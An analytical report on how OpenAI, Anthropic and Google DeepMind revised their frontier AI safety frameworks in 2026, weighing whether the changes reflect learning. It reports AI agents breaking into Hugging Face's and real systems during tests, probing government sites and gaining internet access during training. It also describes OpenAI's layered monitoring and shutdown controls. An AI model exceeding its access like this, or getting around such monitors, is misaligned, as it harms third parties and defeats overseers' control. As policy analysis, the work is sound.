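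OpenAI explained its decision by citing its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk of such harm must be plausible, measurable, and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on its ban on political campaigning with its products and on investigations of misuse.

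OpenAI decided to address the danger of persuasion outside the framework, and it cited no test results in explaining why. It didn't report that its models had proved less persuasive than it had feared, or that it had tried and failed to measure the danger. The decision may be reasonable, but it doesn't look like a lesson from running the framework.

Google DeepMind set its threshold at a model manipulative enough that someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants. In these studies, as Google DeepMind (2026) later described them, researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model or to a comparison without AI. The model is explicitly instructed to steer participants in some cases but not in others. Afterwards, the researchers measure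 attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour. They assess both how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had access to much of the same public research on persuasion but moved in opposite directions. Their internal results may have differed, but OpenAI cited none, and the reason it gave was about which harms its framework should cover. Even if a study showed that a model changes many people's votes, the two companies could still disagree about whether that belongs in a framework for catastrophes.

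Simple imitation does not explain this case either. Google DeepMind links to OpenAI's revised framework, so it knew about that framework and still chose differently. Commercial pressure better explains why a company would drop a burdensome category than why a rival would add one. However, Google DeepMind calls its harmful manipulation threshold "exploratory", so the threshold may add little burden. The company kept it in the next revision, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which lists harmful manipulation among the types of misuse it covers.

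The EU's Code requires companies to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. That is why OpenAI covered exactly these four in its May 2026 compliance document. For manipulation, it called its approach "exploratory" and defined no levels of danger, though it defined three for each of the other risks. It still thought monitoring after release was usually a better answer than testing beforehand.

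OpenAI therefore resumed covering manipulation without clearly changing its view of the danger. Its compliance document also follows California's law in using a much lower threshold for severe harm, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by coercive pressure. A reader who saw only that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind now cover manipulation might conclude that they had come to agree about the danger.

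As with manipulation, the voluntary frameworks diverged on nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI moved these weapons to its research categories in April 2025, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings and that builders face physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material. Anthropic removed them from its policy ten months later without giving a reason, while Google DeepMind kept them. The law led OpenAI to include them in its compliance document, again without setting levels for them.

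The evidence supports different explanations for different revisions. OpenAI either copied the reports and the complaints procedure from Anthropic or took them from a source they shared. Published experiments probably encouraged the work on deception, and European rules explain why OpenAI's compliance document covers manipulation. The competitor clauses, which matter most to anyone relying on the promises, have the weakest connection to anything the companies observed.

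### Why three firms are not three witnesses

Three newspapers that print the same agency report give a reader one account of an event. The companies aren't quite so dependent on one another, but they share advisers, published research and incentives. Statisticians have a formula for how much several related observations are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of observations and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Three companies count as three observations if their mistakes are unrelated (*r* = 0), and as one if they all make the same mistake (*r* = 1). The formula comes from averaging measurements, where errors in different directions tend to cancel out but a shared error remains however many measurements there are.

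With an invented but plausible correlation of 0.8, three companies count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15 independent companies. Adding more barely helps. METR counts twelve developers with published frameworks, and at the same correlation all twelve would count as about 1.22, with the total staying below 1.25 however many were added.

| Correlation | Three companies count as | Twelve companies count as |
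|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the earlier example, a company's remark that thresholds had proved ambiguous moved an undecided reader from 50% to 56% confidence that the revision reflected learning. Three such remarks would raise that to 68% if they were independent, but only to about 57% if they were so correlated that they counted as 1.15 independent remarks. The formula is only a rough guide here, because corporate statements aren't measurements and nobody knows the true correlation, which probably varies by subject. It should be high for the competitor clauses and lower for OpenAI's discovery that its method of grading safeguarded models was flawed.

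### Can rivals vouch for each other?

A defender of the companies could reply that rivals have no reason to support one another's excuses. If Anthropic had loosened its rules without good cause, OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have kept stricter ones and advertised them to customers and legislators. Both adopted similar rules instead, so perhaps all three companies saw the same problem.

Agreement among rivals is good evidence for a revision when a company would gain by exposing its rival. The developers had less reason to do this over the competitor clauses, because all three wanted much the same freedom. A company that attacks another's exception will find it harder to defend its own, and once several companies have one, each looks less unusual. Their agreement shows that the clause suits frontier developers, but it doesn't show whether the clause makes anyone safer.

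Copying doesn't prove bad faith either. OpenAI may have studied Anthropic's reports and adopted them because it judged them better than its own procedures. Its footnote crediting Anthropic counts in its favour. But suppose one developer changes its rule because its tests failed, and another copies the new rule because it helps with a product launch. The two rules will match, but only the first is evidence about thresholds. The copy would be useful evidence if the second developer had first tried the rule on its own models.

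Agreement is more convincing when it goes against the companies' interests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have applied stricter safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI also explains that a model's failure on some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that success on them doesn't establish that it has reached that level. This is close to Anthropic's account of its zone of ambiguity. A company that wanted an excuse to do less would have preferred to treat unclear results as safe.

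The developers' shared experience supports the claim that thresholds are ambiguous, but not any particular response to that ambiguity. In April 2025, OpenAI was still committed to halting development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. If ambiguity alone made such commitments unworkable, OpenAI should have had the same trouble with its own.

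Companies can also copy each other's stricter rules. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at similar cost. Williams and Freund hope other companies will promise the same. If Anthropic delayed a release to install a protection that Google DeepMind had developed, it would be copying a competitor, but readers would have little reason to suspect that its explanation was an excuse.

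Agreement among the companies would be much stronger evidence if each could show, with dated documents, what it had concluded before reading the others' revisions. They could also test the same threshold separately and give their results to an outside evaluator before comparing them. Support from a government laboratory that had run its own tests and gains nothing from looser rules would help more than another company's announcement. If steps like these lowered the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2, the same three companies would count as slightly more than two independent sources.

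## Whether later conduct bore out the stated lessons

A company that has learned something should act on it later, even when that costs money. Alder, the imagined firm that gave up its promise because its tests were ambiguous, should consider a strict rule again if its tests start to give clear results. Birch gave up the same promise to protect a product launch, so clear results give it no reason to bring the promise back. The two firms will probably behave differently over time, even though they published the same sentence.

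Later conduct is useful evidence only where a company that had learned from its experience would act differently from one that was rationalizing. Both would stop work after a break-in that made the news, the first to fix the fault and the second to limit the damage to its reputation. Both would also sign a statement in favour of caution. An expensive precaution is better evidence if nobody forced it on the company, or if the company keeps it after the press has lost interest.

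### What the February accounts predicted

Nobody published a list of forecasts with RSP 3.0, but the arguments for it imply several. Williams and Freund added a warning.

| Prediction | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier company will slow down significantly because of its safety framework | Karnofsky | A long delay that a framework required |
| A company that pauses alone will look alarmist and encourage its rivals | Karnofsky | A lone pause that others respect or copy |
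| Nonbinding Roadmap goals will still get work done | Anthropic, Karnofsky | Goals that Anthropic misses or quietly drops |
| Other companies may adopt something like Risk Reports | Karnofsky | No imitators after a year or two |
| Other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open | Williams and Freund | Rivals that keep or tighten their rules |

The predictions about slowing down matter most, because Anthropic's case for dropping its pause commitment depended on them. They are also hard to refute. Karnofsky did not say how long a slowdown must be to count as significant. He also allowed that a unilateral pause might be right if the evidence or the politics changed, and both changed a good deal within six months.

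### Which pauses came from a framework

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while being tested for hacking ability. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or delayed work. Most of the table's entries for OpenAI come from its own posts, including *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, and pretraining is the earlier stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text.

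| Work stopped or delayed | Stated reason or trigger | Length | Required by a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | Varied, as OpenAI cleared each run separately | Apparently not |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The incident and Astra's possible abilities | Two weeks | Apparently not |
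| OpenAI: work on Astra without the new security controls | Astra might be Critical | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Yes |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | Stronger safeguards needed first | Until 28 August | Unclear |
| Anthropic: some higher-risk training environments | Security and alignment work, after its models breached real systems in tests | Several weeks | Apparently not |
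| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training gained internet access | 11 days | Apparently not |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Still held back on 18 November | Unclear |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | No |

Only the slowdown on Astra clearly followed from a framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI gave mixed reasons for the two-week pause. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible abilities, and two weeks later it said it had paused after the incident to strengthen the systems it trains models on.

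The September pause followed another incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called the pause the company's second in three months. Sources disagree about the date of the incident. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* puts it on 2 September and the restart on 1 October. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives 20 September and a pause of 11 days. An 11-day pause that began on 20 September would end on 1 October, so 2 September is probably a mistake.

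Whether any of this was "significant" depends on what it is compared with. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 11 days is about an eighth. The Amodei quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site that is otherwise a weak source.

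Nothing in the table comes close to the multi-year pause that Karnofsky thought the old RSP might require. OpenAI also kept releasing models. Its list of safety posts, *Safety*, includes an October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra later that month, and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

Karnofsky predicted that frameworks would not slow a frontier company, but one has done so by weeks. The prediction has held so far only if delays shorter than months do not count.

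### What the Critical designation shows

OpenAI's handling of Astra also bears on two lessons Anthropic drew from running its own framework, one of which was that thresholds are ambiguous. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. That uncertainty lasted less than four weeks, whereas Anthropic had spent more than nine months unable to show that the risk in biology was either low or high.

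The evidence in cybersecurity was better. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found and exploited unknown flaws.

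An expert can check fairly quickly whether an attack on a test machine works, but nobody can safely run the corresponding check for a biological weapon. Anthropic's lesson therefore looks sound for biology, the only example it gave, but less sound as a claim about thresholds in general.

The other lesson was that people avoid declaring a threshold crossed when the consequences are severe. OpenAI did declare one crossed, but the consequences were limited. Astra work could continue wherever it met the stricter controls, and on 1 September OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. The declaration delayed OpenAI by some weeks, but it remained among the leading developers. If anything, this supports Karnofsky's view that a company will be more honest about its models when the consequences of doing so are manageable.

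It also shows what OpenAI gained in 2025 by dropping the medium grade as its condition for release. The company slowed down because of the framework and decided for itself when to end the slowdown.

### Anthropic slows down alone

Anthropic's training delay is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that one company shouldn't slow down by itself. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* on 30 November, the day Amodei published the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report relaying TechCrunch, Anthropic said it had made the decision independently of any safety incident. No rule in the RSP required the delay.

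Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), in Japanese, is the most detailed account. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller research runs continued. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

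Anthropic also began a trial of a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making the next one more capable, though safety researchers may use it. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait is roughly what one would expect from a company that thinks it can do more if its rivals must do the same, but a company that wanted credit for a gesture that demanded little of it might also choose 14 days.

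Karnofsky had expected people to see a lone slowdown as crying wolf, but the main complaint about this one was that it was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker objected instead that Amodei's plan was dangerous because it would give a regulator too much power. Investors weren't alarmed. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public at $83, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that they rose about 8% that morning, to $98.85.

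This reception doesn't show that Karnofsky was wrong in February. By November the public had been reading for four months about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and OpenAI had paused twice. The same announcement might have looked foolish in the calmer conditions he was describing.

It is also too early to say whether the delay encouraged rivals. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Even if that is right, the releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they can't have been a response to it.

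OpenAI responded within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they wanted developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Elsewhere, OpenAI has promised to work on shared standards with or without government support.

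None of this required much of OpenAI. As InfoCom notes, the proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits, and outsiders can't verify the scores that OpenAI published. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. But a rival that saw Anthropic's caution purely as a competitive opportunity would have had little reason to propose common limits the same day.

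After RSP 3.0, Anthropic gave up six weeks of pretraining, though no incident or rule forced it to. That fits badly with the harshest reading of RSP 3.0, that Anthropic wanted to be free to go as fast as it could. It fits better with Karnofsky's complaint about being bound in advance, because Anthropic's leaders slowed down when they thought it wise and kept the power to decide otherwise.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a kind of pause commitment, but it has no threshold, test or deadline. thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Outsiders can't predict from Amodei's essay which of these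 will happen next time.

### Risk Reports and Roadmap goals

Anthropic has roughly kept to its schedule for Risk Reports. It published one with RSP 3.0 on 24 February and another in August, when the six-month deadline fell. The reports have also disclosed facts that reflect badly on the company, such as the contractor traffic that ran without the biological weapons classifiers.

There is less evidence about the Roadmap. Anthropic's early success in automating attacks on its own classifiers supports the prediction that nonbinding goals get work done, but the company might have done the same work without a Roadmap. If Anthropic publicly marked a goal as missed and explained why, that would be better evidence of whether its grading is honest.

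By November Anthropic thought its security and alignment needed enough work to justify delaying pretraining of its next model. The Roadmap was supposed to get such work done in time. Either its goals weren't ambitious enough or the models improved faster than Anthropic had planned for, and the company could say which in its next update.

No other leading developer seems to have copied Risk Reports closely. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. These documents would cover risks inside the company, as Risk Reports partly do, but the guidelines describe what developers should prepare, not a regular public report.

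Amodei believes that competition spreads good practices. He says he asks new hires at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a practice to please their new employer. In the clearest example of copying in 2026, Anthropic offered access to outside evaluators and OpenAI then promised to match it, but OpenAI delivered narrower terms.

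Williams and Freund's fear that other developers would weaken their commitments has not come true so far. OpenAI kept its rule on Critical models after Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment, and then applied that rule. In April, Google DeepMind added an earlier tier of capability levels. That could change, because OpenAI has not finished rewriting its framework.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

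OpenAI made its practices stricter after July, following a specific and publicly visible failure. RSP 3.0, by contrast, changed Anthropic's rules because of a general problem, which the company described without naming a particular failure.

In August OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on models that employees were using and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the most dangerous work. This was a damaging admission to make a few weeks after a break-in, and it identified a mistaken belief that the company knew where the danger was greatest.

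The new monitoring begins with simple detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on its more capable models, and by November it was monitoring every internal use of models with tools.

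OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, it can run those models about 17% less than it could without monitoring. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen a less demanding measure.

The company then learned that its first correction was too small. After July it had reduced its training systems' internet connections but kept some, and in September a model in training still gained limited access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI resumed training in October, it cut frontier training off from the internet until adequate safeguards are in place. According to IT之家, it also built a system that can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order. Singh reports that it told more than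 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

This sequence looks like single-loop learning, since OpenAI twice changed its methods for containing its models but kept the same aim. The second change probably depended on the evidence, because OpenAI would have had much less reason to give up the connections it had kept if September had passed without an incident.

The requirement for safety cases is less firm than the monitoring. On 28 September OpenAI wrote that structured documents "should be required" and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November it was describing safety cases as something it had introduced, and acknowledged that its measures would slow its releases. Nobody outside the company can yet know how good a case has to be, or whether a weak one has ever stopped a training run.

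OpenAI's account of the pause has also become more flattering with time. In September, the company paused because a model had got out. InfoCom, again relaying TechCrunch, connects the pause to a series of incidents. By 30 November, OpenAI was presenting it as an example of safety and security work that put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the summary of its statement in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only the later one might think the company had paused on principle.

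### The case for scepticism

A sceptic can explain all of OpenAI's changes without assuming the company learned anything, because almost any company would promise better safeguards under the same pressure. OpenAI had broken into another firm's systems and made headlines around the world. It faced possible lawsuits, nervous customers and political scrutiny. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, and at the end of that month a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

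The dates weaken this argument a little, because OpenAI announced its new monitoring on 18 August, before Hawley's inquiry, although it could easily have seen an inquiry coming. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach, a remark Axios also reported, but this doesn't help its case much. Either the breach explains less of the change than OpenAI's candour about it suggests, or the remark was untrue and OpenAI was playing down the best evidence that it had learned something.

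Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that had learned would pause after such a break-in with a probability of 0.95, and a company protecting its image would do so with a probability of 0.9. The pause would then raise an undecided reader's confidence that the company had learned from 50% to only 51%. If the probabilities of still paying for the monitoring a year later, when few people are watching, are 0.8 and 0.3, that evidence alone would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 73%. By December 2026, OpenAI had been paying for the monitoring for less than five months.

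Sceptics also point to the reported breakup of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

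An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team, and said that the people leading its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin's article reported the denial. Constantin's outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

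Both sides say that different leaders are responsible for different dangers, but they disagree about whether a single team still exists. This matters for the framework because a danger can involve more than one subject. An agent that attacks another company during a test is a problem of both cybersecurity and control, and Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all of such a danger. Jain may do so, but a reader would need to know how many people work for her on these assessments, and whether that number went up or down after July.

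Even if the Financial Times is right about the reorganization, the monitoring still counts as evidence of learning, because a company can split up a team carelessly and learn something important two weeks later. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was moving resources towards safety. But if OpenAI had just discovered how little it understood about the dangers in its own research, it would have had good reason to strengthen its Preparedness team publicly, and it did not announce that.

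### A framework still unpublished

OpenAI appears not to have published the new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, more than three months after it promised to revise the old one. The framework is not in OpenAI's list of safety posts from 7 October to 9 November, and neither of the company's major safety statements later in November seems to have introduced it. Its absence from the list is weak evidence, but a new version of the company's main safety policy would probably have attracted attention. OpenAI published a legal compliance document in May, but that was before the incident, so it can't be the promised revision.

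OpenAI gave no deadline, and it may be sensible to try new procedures before writing them down. It had also said in September that it was working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases. For now, though, its published framework requires neither the wider monitoring nor training without internet access, so the company could end either without amending a public policy or explaining why.
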